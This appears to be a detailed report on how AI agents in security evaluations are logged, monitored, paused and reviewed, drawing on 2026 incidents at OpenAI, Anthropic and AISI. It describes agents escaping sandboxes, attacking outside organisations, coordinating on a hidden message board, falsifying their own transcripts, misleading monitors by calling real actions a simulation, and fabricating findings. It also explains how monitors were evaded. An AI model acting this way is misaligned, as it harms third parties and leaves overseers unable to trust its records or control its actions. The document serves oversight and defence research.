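The last field links the entries together. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before it:

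fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

If someone changes entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate the fingerprints from that entry onward, so the operator should regularly save the latest fingerprint on another machine. The method also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

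### Why the agent should not be able to write to its own record

An agent may have a reason to falsify a record if it thinks the record will count against it, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. Some of them found a way to make it appear that they had run a different command from the one they ran. METR found successful falsifications, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

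OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. It also found little evidence that the agents were trying to mislead human reviewers as well as automated graders. OpenAI and METR may mean different copies of the record, so their findings do not necessarily conflict. A transcript is more reliable evidence when the operator can compare it with host or network records that the agent could not alter.

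Keeping those records on the machine that runs the sandbox may not be enough. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. Ten days later, agents read credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Anyone holding such credentials might be able to interfere with the sensors, though this does not show that the agents did.

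A safer design sends each log entry to a separate machine as soon as the event happens. The sandbox has no route to that machine, and the account that adds entries cannot change or delete them. The operator also collects network traffic outside the sandbox. An agent that takes over its own machine can stop sending new host records, but it cannot erase the old ones, and the sudden gap may be a useful warning.

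### What revealed the incidents of 2026

| Incident | First clear signal | Record | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents took over OpenAI's package service | Alert on 27 June about scanning inside the research network | Network traffic | About a day after they gained administrator control |
| The same takeover, which continued into July | Alert on 5 July after the service failed, followed by the discovery of unauthorised accounts and add-ons | Host activity | Nine days after they gained administrator control |
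| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found matching credentials on 20 July | Credentials | Nine days from the first break-in until OpenAI made the connection |
| Agents entered an OpenAI research cluster | Alert on 19 July about unusual use of internal accounts | Credentials | Same day |
| AISI's agents acted against real people | Alert on 28 July about unusual outbound traffic | Network traffic | Up to three days |
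| Anthropic's first three incidents | Review that began on 23 July | Transcript | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Discovery in August of transcripts that the first review had missed | Transcript | About seven months |

OpenAI's and AISI's alerts came from general security monitoring, which was not designed to detect whether an agent was following its instructions. Such monitoring can be fast, but it works only when the agent does something that looks unusual on a network.

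AISI's alert came from traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI had allowed ordinary internet access, so the same attack through an ordinary connection might not have triggered an alert. The team also could not tell from the alert what the agent was doing, and had to examine the agent's activity to find the malicious code it had submitted.

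Anthropic's transcripts contained the evidence, but nothing prompted anyone to look for it until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic then began a review. It says that live monitoring of the logs, or a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs, could have helped. It later explained that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts after the runs.

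The law firm Lowenstein Sandler writes that "logs no one queries are archaeology" and argues that the affected companies in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents failed to notice the activity themselves. The second claim is wrong about Hugging Face, which discovered and disclosed its own breach, but partly right about Anthropic's incidents, since the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

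The table can't show which kind of record is best at detecting overreach, because it includes only incidents that someone discovered. It would omit an incident that left no trace in the records an organisation checks.

### Why the June alert did not stop the test

On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool correctly raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks which services are available on other machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and realised that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary.

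OpenAI gives little explanation for this advice. It is probably because the agents were supposed to be hacking something. Scanning is normal in a security exercise, so an alert about it may look like evidence that the test is working. But the responders already knew more than the alert showed, and using the package service to move through OpenAI's network was not part of the task.

One team had noticed the message board in May, and the June responders had also identified it. But when the service failed in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts both the May observation and the June alert among the warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

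Stopping that one evaluation might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI brought a rebuilt package service online on 6 July, and agents found a new way to reach the internet within two days. Pausing all similar tests until someone had explained the message board would have been more likely to prevent the attack.

OpenAI says that unusual agent behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It is now writing rules that define which behaviours require escalation, which teams must respond, and who can decide to pause the work. Unauthorised coordination between runs is one possible trigger, so the June alert would probably have to go to more senior staff under the new rules.

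### From alert to pause

The time needed to stop an agent has four parts:

time to stop = time to detect + time to notify + time to decide + time to shut down

AISI was slow to detect the problem, but its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. They ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour.

OpenAI responded more slowly on 19 July. Its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to the research cluster and read the stored secrets.

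OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This monitoring used to focus mainly on the company's internal coding agents. OpenAI now aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools, including training and evaluation. The monitors also examine tool calls and sequences of actions.

When a monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show that the alert is false within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

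This changes the default, because in June the evaluation continued unless someone decided to stop it. The new rule still depends on people, but OpenAI is working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers, and on tools that can halt every run of a particular type at once.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This seems plausible, because the agents had created the main message board about two and a half days before the breach and discussed their plans openly. OpenAI found that the agents also wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer.

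But the claim is OpenAI's own retrospective estimate. The company ran its reviews after it knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and it says hindsight made that behaviour easier to find. A page might not have stopped the attack either, since OpenAI's staff received an accurate alert in June and let the run continue.

The estimate would be more useful with a false alarm rate. Suppose an operator has 10,000 runs a day, of which ten leave their scope. A monitor that catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 109 alerts, of which only nine (8%) would be real. If each alert takes half an hour to investigate, the operator would need about 55 hours of staff time a day. The frequent false alerts would also make it harder for staff to take the next one seriously.

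### Should a monitor read the agent's reasoning?

After its incidents, Anthropic built a live monitor for its own evaluations. Anthropic says the monitor looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks its evaluation partners to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during each run. AISI is introducing live monitoring too. A monitor should have a copy of the scope so that it can distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised ones.

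Anthropic reports that its new monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents. This is a weak test because Anthropic built the monitors in response to those incidents. Its tests of an older kind of monitor are more informative.

The older monitor, which checks transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of the actions that Claude Mythos 5 took in the malicious-package incident. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the inputs, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

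In the incident with the internal research model, by contrast, the monitor flagged the run, probably only because the model had recognised the harm it was causing and described it in its reasoning. Its actions alone looked much like a normal exercise.

A monitor could therefore check each action twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and raise an alert if the action looks dangerous either time. This would have caught both incidents, but it takes more compute and would probably produce more false alarms.

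Monitoring also becomes less useful if training teaches models to hide their reasoning. A model that learns which thoughts lead to a lower reward may stop writing them down without changing what it does. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. It has since added technical safeguards against this mistake. It also changed the live monitor it uses during training to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

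### Approval before risky actions

Some actions, such as publishing a package, messaging a stranger, deleting a record or using a newly found password, can cause harm immediately, so reviewing them only afterwards is not enough. A harness can hold such an action until a person or another model approves it.

OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions and can block them or ask the user to confirm them. OpenAI tested this reviewer on runs from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI calls this result preliminary and does not give an exact percentage.

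In OpenAI's computer-use tests, the reviewer removed about 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures but only 25% of GPT-6 Astra's. Perhaps the few failures of a more careful model are harder for a reviewer to recognise.

Claude Code has a similar "auto mode". Its reviewer checks each proposed action that the user has not already allowed by a general rule. If the reviewer denies an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, Claude Code asks the user whether to approve the action.

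Anthropic tested this reviewer on its first three incidents. The third column of the table is calculated from the second, assuming that every action has the same, independent chance of denial.

| Model | Actions denied | Average number of actions before three denials in a row | Behaviour after a denial, in limited tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 66% | 7 | Often tried a similar action again |
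| Opus 4.7 | 55% | 11 | Generally stopped attacking the real company |
| Research model | 7% | About 3,100 | Rarely continued the attack |

The calculated wait for the research model is probably too long, because its denials may have come close together. Still, a user would be far less likely to hear about its run than about the other two. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents but might not have reliably prevented harm by the research model.

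Not all the actions the reviewer allowed were mistakes, since many steps in an attack are harmless by themselves. The 7% is worrying mainly because the reviewer had been told not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise, and the research model's attack on a real company looked like such an exercise. In a penetration test, the reviewer would constantly face the same difficulty. It would need the list of authorised systems and a reliable record of each action's destination to distinguish an attack on the client from an attack on someone else.

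Anthropic also tested its July claim that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the incidents. Its cyber classifiers would have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. Even without those instructions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the agent reached the internet. These results support the claim, but such classifiers would also stop most authorised tests.

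### Approving by habit

A tester who knows the client and the contract may notice something that a reviewing model misses, but testers get tired. If a run has 1,000 actions and the harness requires approval for one in five, the tester has to answer 200 requests, which takes 100 minutes at 30 seconds each. Most of the requests will be harmless, and after approving the first 150 without a problem, the tester may not read the next one carefully.

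The incident reports of 2026 contain only indirect evidence of this problem. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. OpenAI's on-call staff had an accurate alert in June but did not stop the test. These people were assessing warnings rather than approving an agent's actions one by one, and they may have had reasons other than habit for not acting.

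The harness can reduce the number of requests to the tester by automatically blocking all addresses outside the scope and allowing routine actions inside it, so that the tester considers only unusual cases. Each request should show the destination, the credential and the likely effect, taken from the harness's own records. The agent's explanation can be useful, but the tester should not have to rely on it, since Mythos 5's explanations misled Anthropic's monitor.

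An operator can also measure how carefully people review requests by occasionally including a harmless test request they should refuse. If they approve it, the harness does not carry it out, and the operator learns that the approval step is not working.

If nobody is available to answer the agent, the safest automatic reply is "no". An agent can take a vaguer reply as approval, as Astra sometimes did in AISI's simulation.

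### Common formats for logs

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for records of what software does. Its basic record of an operation is a span, which has a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. A span can have a parent span, so spans suit sub-agents well. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers model inputs and outputs, measurements, model calls and agent operations. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the span for a model call, including calls in which the model requests a tool.

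These conventions were still in development in May, with no public date for a stable version, according to Greptime (2026), a database company. Version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for the old name could miss newer records. Version 1.41 required each tool call's label to include the tool's name. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, advises companies to adopt the conventions but track which version they use.

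An operator can use the OpenTelemetry format for a security test but doesn't have to. Its conventions are for generative AI in general, so a tester would probably have to add fields for the authorised scope, the scope check and the person who approved an action. Host activity and traces on outside services need separate records.

### Duties to keep records

In its 2008 guide to security testing, NIST covers penetration tests but assumes that people carry them out. It advises testers to keep a step-by-step log, partly so that the client can distinguish the test from a real attack. NIST's general catalogue of security controls covers what logs should contain and how to protect them from unauthorised changes. US federal agencies must follow the catalogue, but it is generally voluntary for private companies.

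NIST started work on agent standards in early 2026. It also consulted on how organisations should identify agents, give them permissions and link logged actions to them. The consultation covered the general use of agents in organisations, not security testing, and created no legal duty.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but only if the Act classifies them as high-risk. Other articles require providers and users of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under the Act, people who oversee these systems should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations.

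These duties were due to start in August 2026 but do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Even then, Article 12 will probably not cover most security tests by agents. Penetration testing is not one of the listed uses, and the Act generally exempts the testing of AI models and systems before they go on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but Article 12 would still apply only if the system were high-risk. If an agent tests somebody else's high-risk system, that system's logs may record part of the attack.

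Six months would also be too short for some investigations. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so an operator that deleted its transcripts after six months might never have discovered it. But keeping records longer is riskier, because the records of a security test can contain personal data and details of unfixed flaws.

A client can close some of these gaps by specifying in the test contract which records the tester must keep, for how long, and who may read them. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies also check whether their agreements with AI providers and evaluation companies require those firms to notify them of any incident that reaches their systems. An organisation that an agent attacks by mistake usually has no contract with the operator, so it may have to rely on the operator to read its own logs and report what it finds.

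## How reliable is a review of transcripts after the run?

A review after the run comes too late to prevent harm, but reviewers can read the whole run and ask questions that nobody thought of while it was in progress. Anthropic found all four of its break-ins this way. No team of people can read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, so models do most of the reading, and the people in charge have to check whether the models' reports are correct and what the models missed.

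### From a definition to a finding

Reviewers first define the behaviour they are looking for. A model reading the transcripts would apply a vague word such as "overreach" inconsistently, so reviewers might have it check whether the agent contacted an address that was not on the permitted list. The wording can change the result considerably. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

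METR and Redwood used GPT-5.6 Sol to run twelve scans of about 1,300 transcripts, each for a different behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to delete messages. The model went through each transcript one context window at a time. It listed the most relevant actions, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5.

People have to check the passages the model flags, because many are false alarms. METR's scan for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were genuine. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the runs the model did not flag, because checking only the flagged passages won't reveal the cases it missed.

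The last step is to compare the transcripts with network and host records. If the network log shows a connection to an outside company that does not appear in any transcript, a transcript may be incomplete, or a program may have kept running after the agent's tool call ended.

Tools such as Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which works with AISI's Inspect testing software, let a reviewer ask a model the same question about every transcript in a collection. They make a scan easier to run and repeat, but its accuracy still depends on the question, the model and the transcripts, so reviewers have to measure error rates on runs like their own.

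### Four reviews of very different depth

The large reviews of 2026 had different purposes. Anthropic searched its past evaluations for rare break-ins, while METR and Redwood studied one known attack in detail. Hugging Face, the victim, used a model on its own machines to reconstruct the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the company counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

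| Reviewer | Relation to the agents | Material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Trained and tested them | 141,006 runs |
| AISI | Tested them | About 40,000 transcripts |
| METR and Redwood | Outside investigators | About 1,300 transcripts, and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Hugging Face | Victim of the attack | About 17,600 events |

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified its first three incidents by the next day. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing Anthropic's 141,006 runs would cost over $40 million. The comparison is rough, because the Hugging Face transcripts were unusually long and METR also used the credits to analyse the messages. But it helps explain why a company might scan everything quickly and study only a few runs in depth.

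Hugging Face's own records could show what the agents did on its servers, but METR needed the agents' reasoning to investigate why they did it.

### Why most flags would be false

Anthropic's July account gives no error rates for its scan. Suppose that a model detects 90% of the runs with a break-in and wrongly flags 1% of the others. With six true cases among 141,006 runs, the expected results are:

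| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with a break-in | 5.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Other runs | 1,410 | 139,590 | 141,000 |

The precision of the scan is the share of its flags that are correct:

precision = 5.4 ÷ (5.4 + 1,410) ≈ 0.4%

Only about one flag in 260 would be real. At half an hour per flag, a person would need about 700 hours, or nearly 18 working weeks, to check them all. Anthropic identified its incidents within a day or so, so its search probably produced far fewer false flags, or models sorted through most of them.

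A better detection rate would hardly change the precision, because there are only six cases to find. The false alarm rate matters much more. For half the flags to be real, the model could wrongly flag no more than about one run in 26,000.

Having a second model check every flag is one way to get closer to this. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 19 flags would remain, five of them real. But the second model may well make the same mistakes as the first. In the malicious-package incident, the agent's repeated claim that everything was a simulation misled Anthropic's older monitor, and such a claim could mislead both models.

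A network record provides a more independent check. Suppose it shows that only 500 of the runs contacted an outside address, including the six with a break-in. Scanning only those 500 would produce about five false flags and five correct ones. Finding those runs takes little computing, because an ordinary program can search a network log for addresses.

### Transcripts that the search left out

A narrowed search works only if reviewers correctly identify which runs to include. Anthropic's July review relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent helps decide where to look. In September, Anthropic said this search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, and scanning the missing transcripts turned up the fourth incident.

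Even a perfect scan of the original 141,006 runs would not have found that incident. The discovery also lends some support to outside review, since preparing for METR's investigation exposed the gap before METR had reported anything.

Anthropic then broadened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is about 3,400 times as many as in July. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the search would have wrongly flagged about 4.8 million transcripts, so it was presumably much more selective. A selective search is good at finding obvious break-ins but might miss one that looks like ordinary work.

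The result also depends on what counted as a case. Anthropic later disclosed the false police tip and the borrowed access tokens. Both were unwanted actions on real websites, but a search for break-ins like the first four might reasonably have passed over them.

### Estimating what a scan missed

Reading a sample of unflagged runs is useful for finding common behaviour but works poorly for rare events. In the example above, the scan leaves about 139,600 runs unflagged. If reviewers read 300 of them and find no break-ins, up to about 1% of the rest, or around 1,400 runs, could still contain one. If only one break-in remains, reviewers would need to read about half of the unflagged runs for an even chance of finding it.

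Reviewers can test the scan by adding transcripts known to contain the behaviour to the collection and counting how many the model flags. A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. A scan that catches six out of six known cases could have a true detection rate as low as 61%, while one that catches 50 out of 50 probably detects at least 94%.

The drawback of known cases is that they resemble past failures. METR's first scans for deception missed the agents' successful attempts to falsify their records. The researchers found these only when they followed up on an earlier scan and wrote a new one for that behaviour. The new scan also missed some cases, including one by PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the message board.

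### How complete was METR's evidence?

METR and Redwood could check their collection of transcripts against a second record of the same events, the message board. If an agent posted a message there, its transcript should contain the action that wrote the message. The researchers could therefore pick messages at random and search the transcripts for the agents that posted them.

OpenAI first gave the researchers about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the researchers tried to trace 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face to their authors and succeeded with only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the collection of transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

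OpenAI then invited the researchers back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it used a much simpler rule and included every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July whose transcript mentioned the main board. Out of 100 random messages, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for another six. METR concludes that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true share could be slightly below 95%, but the new collection clearly improves on the earlier one.

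The extra transcripts changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some records. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, its report would have left this out.

Some evidence was still missing because the agents' environments sometimes reset, which erased recent activity from the transcript, and because some transcripts ended early. METR thinks it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The collection also excluded agents that never mentioned the board, so it provides little evidence about how the rest of the tens of thousands of agents behaved.

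### Times and altered records

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To order events across different runs, the researchers looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example in a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between.

They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test favours stretches of a run with many clock readings, so errors elsewhere are probably larger. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for them were within a few minutes. The estimates are good enough to follow the main events of the attack, but not to tell which of two agents acted first if they acted seconds apart.

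About 7% of the transcripts contain small falsifications, whose effect METR and OpenAI describe differently. METR also looked for larger falsifications and found none, but acknowledges that a sufficiently successful one might leave no sign in the transcript.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the cluster that ran the package service, so the agents could have edited or deleted old messages by then. METR considers this unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it and every attempt in the transcripts seems to have failed. But the transcripts cover an earlier period, so they can't rule it out.

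### When the reviewer is also a model

METR's analysis agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, produced well over a thousand pages. The researchers checked what they could, but often had to accept the agents' conclusions. The researchers know of several errors. One agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two collections of transcripts.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one run, an agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked another analysis agent, running the same model, to look again, and its account was worse. It suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved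 the change.

Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but cannot rule out that it was sometimes misleading. Using a model from another developer would reduce this concern, although that model could still judge the agents too charitably.

Correct results don't help a transcript review if nobody has time to read them. METR ran twelve scans but could not read or use much of the analysis from three of them, which covered joint projects, team structures and attempts to evade security checks. More computing power would not have helped, because the researchers had already run the scans.

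METR got somewhat better results with better prompts, but it still thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its agents' errors. However, there was far too much material for people to read. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, and many of the transcripts were several times longer.

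A developer's safeguards can also interfere with a review. Sol's cyber classifiers initially caused problems, presumably because the transcripts were full of attacks, and OpenAI had to give METR a version of Sol without the classifiers. Hugging Face avoided depending on a developer in this way by running a model on its own machines. That also kept its logs, which could contain passwords and private data, inside the company.

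### Who should investigate?

A developer knows its own systems best, but has an interest in how serious an incident appears. In its July account, which it later revised, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. An outside investigator has less reason to favour one explanation, but usually needs the developer's permission to see the evidence.

In late July, METR proposed that companies log cases in which agents act against their users' intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reports. METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely. It had already documented 44 such incidents in a report on agents used inside AI companies, so the proposal was not only a response to the Hugging Face incident.

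Such an investigation would try to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. It would also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

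The investigation at OpenAI began within days of the proposal and met only part of it.

| Access that METR's proposal calls for | What METR had at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| All the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the prototype behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | Eventually, most activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
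| Searches of the training data | None, because the agreement excluded the causes in training |

OpenAI had deactivated the prototype and says that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out replays like those Kumari describes Anthropic running with Mythos 5, so METR could not measure how often the prototype would repeat the behavior.

Critics objected that three researchers were too few and that the scope was too narrow. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how good OpenAI's response had been, or whether its remedies would work. The agreed period ended on 13 July, six days before agents took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

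The criticism of the scope seems fair, because those questions matter most for predicting whether something similar will happen again. OpenAI was less restrictive with data. METR had offered to publish after the first visit and state clearly what was missing, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited it to 30 in the report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld details of how it had trained the prototype. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the redactions that the report points out.

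One reason METR gives for not demanding more is that a difficult investigation could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It admits that this concern affected its judgement while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its findings. It took no payment from OpenAI apart from free credits.

This is a problem as long as access is voluntary, because a company that expects a damaging report can decline. Voluntary access also gives the investigator an incentive to be gentle, and readers can't tell how much this affected the wording. A legal duty to admit investigators would remove much of the pressure on both sides.

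### Better terms, and their limits

METR's later agreements with Anthropic are broader in some ways. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR's investigation of the four break-ins can include transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may also share confidential information with METR. This should let METR look for a wider pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI. But the work can continue past the initial eight weeks only if both sides agree, so Anthropic can still end it before METR considers it complete.

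In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have access broadly comparable to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, but Anthropic may redact some information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work.

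An earlier review had much stricter terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but did neither. The reviewers did not change any of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

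The formal terms are therefore a poor guide to how much readers see. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

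That assessment did not concern security incidents, and Anthropic might have less reason to hide a transcript of an old test than details of its research. But an incident report can contain unfixed flaws and victims' names, so some redaction is usually justified. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

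## How can the agent's reported findings be checked?

An operator can review the transcript to see what the agent did, but a client mainly wants to know whether the flaws in the final report exist. An agent can find a real flaw in a system it was not authorized to test, or stay in scope and report a flaw that does not exist. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 found and exploited vulnerabilities in the real namesake of its fictional target. If the report had only listed those vulnerabilities, it would have looked like good work.

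### Five checks

A useful report includes a proof of concept, a program or set of steps that demonstrates the flaw. Someone other than the agent should first repeat the proof on a fresh copy of the target, since the flaw may exist only because the agent changed a setting or left a login open during the run. A live network has no fresh copy, so the client may have to supply a test version or let a person repeat the steps on the network itself.

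The second check is a test that succeeds only if the flaw exists. The reviewer can, for example, run the same proof on a repaired copy and confirm that it fails there. Suppose that 20% of an agent's claims are real, and that a test succeeds for 95% of the real ones and for a share *f* of the false ones. After a success, the chance that the flaw is real is

(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × *f*)

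If half of the false claims pass, the chance is only 32%. If 1% of them pass, it is 96%.

The reviewer compares the report with the logged actions. Each claim should match a tool call and its output, and the network record should show that the request went to the system named in the report. The reviewer also checks the destinations and credentials against the authorized scope to determine whether the agent used permitted means.

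The fourth check removes duplicates. If ten pages of a website rely on the same faulty code, the client has only one flaw to fix. An operator with thousands of findings may want to do this earlier to avoid testing the same flaw repeatedly.

Finally, a person judges how serious the flaw is, which depends on what the software is for. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), Peter Stöckli of GitHub's Security Lab gives the example of a function that runs commands, which a library may offer on purpose. Running commands is a vulnerability only if it is an unintended side effect, and attackers can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach the function.

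### A login bypass that fails the second check

Suppose an agent reports that it can open the practice shop's order administration page without logging in. As proof, it gives a web request sent without a login, for which the shop returned status code 200, which means the request succeeded.

| Check | What the reviewer does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Repeats the request on a fresh copy of the shop | Status 200 again |
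| Second | Adds a random string to an order on the fresh copy and repeats the request | Status 200, but no string in the response |
| Second, to test the test | Logs in as the administrator and opens the same page | The string appears |

The shop had returned its login form, which it also sends with status 200. ARTEMIS similarly mistook a return to the login page for a successful login. Repeating the request could not expose the error, because the shop sends the same response every time. The random string could appear only if the shop disclosed the order. Logging in as the administrator confirms that the reviewer put the string in the right place.

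The reviewer can now reject this claim, although the shop might still have some other login flaw.

### Invented results

The agent in this example misread a real response, but agents also report things that never happened. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its claims, as a legitimate tester would.

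Anthropic gives no count of the false claims, which it called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But Anthropic (2026) reports that the same way of operating has since spread, so attackers evidently find it useful despite the false claims.

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In his talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examines a machine-written report sent to his project. The report attributed a nonexistent crash to a nonexistent function and included output from an invented debugging session. Searching the code for the function's name would have been enough to reject the report.

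Other fabrications are harder to catch. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In that study, agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to do so. Reviewers should therefore be wary of evidence produced by the agent. A screenshot might show an imitation that the agent built, so the reviewer should open the real application.

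### Why a captured flag proves less than it seems

A flag shows that the agent obtained a certain string, but not how. OpenAI's agents, for example, could calculate the flag for any ExploitGym task. An agent might also find a published solution or read the flag in a file left exposed in the exercise. AISI found cheating in its cyber evaluations, and METR found that agents had cheated in some of their apparently successful runs on long tasks.

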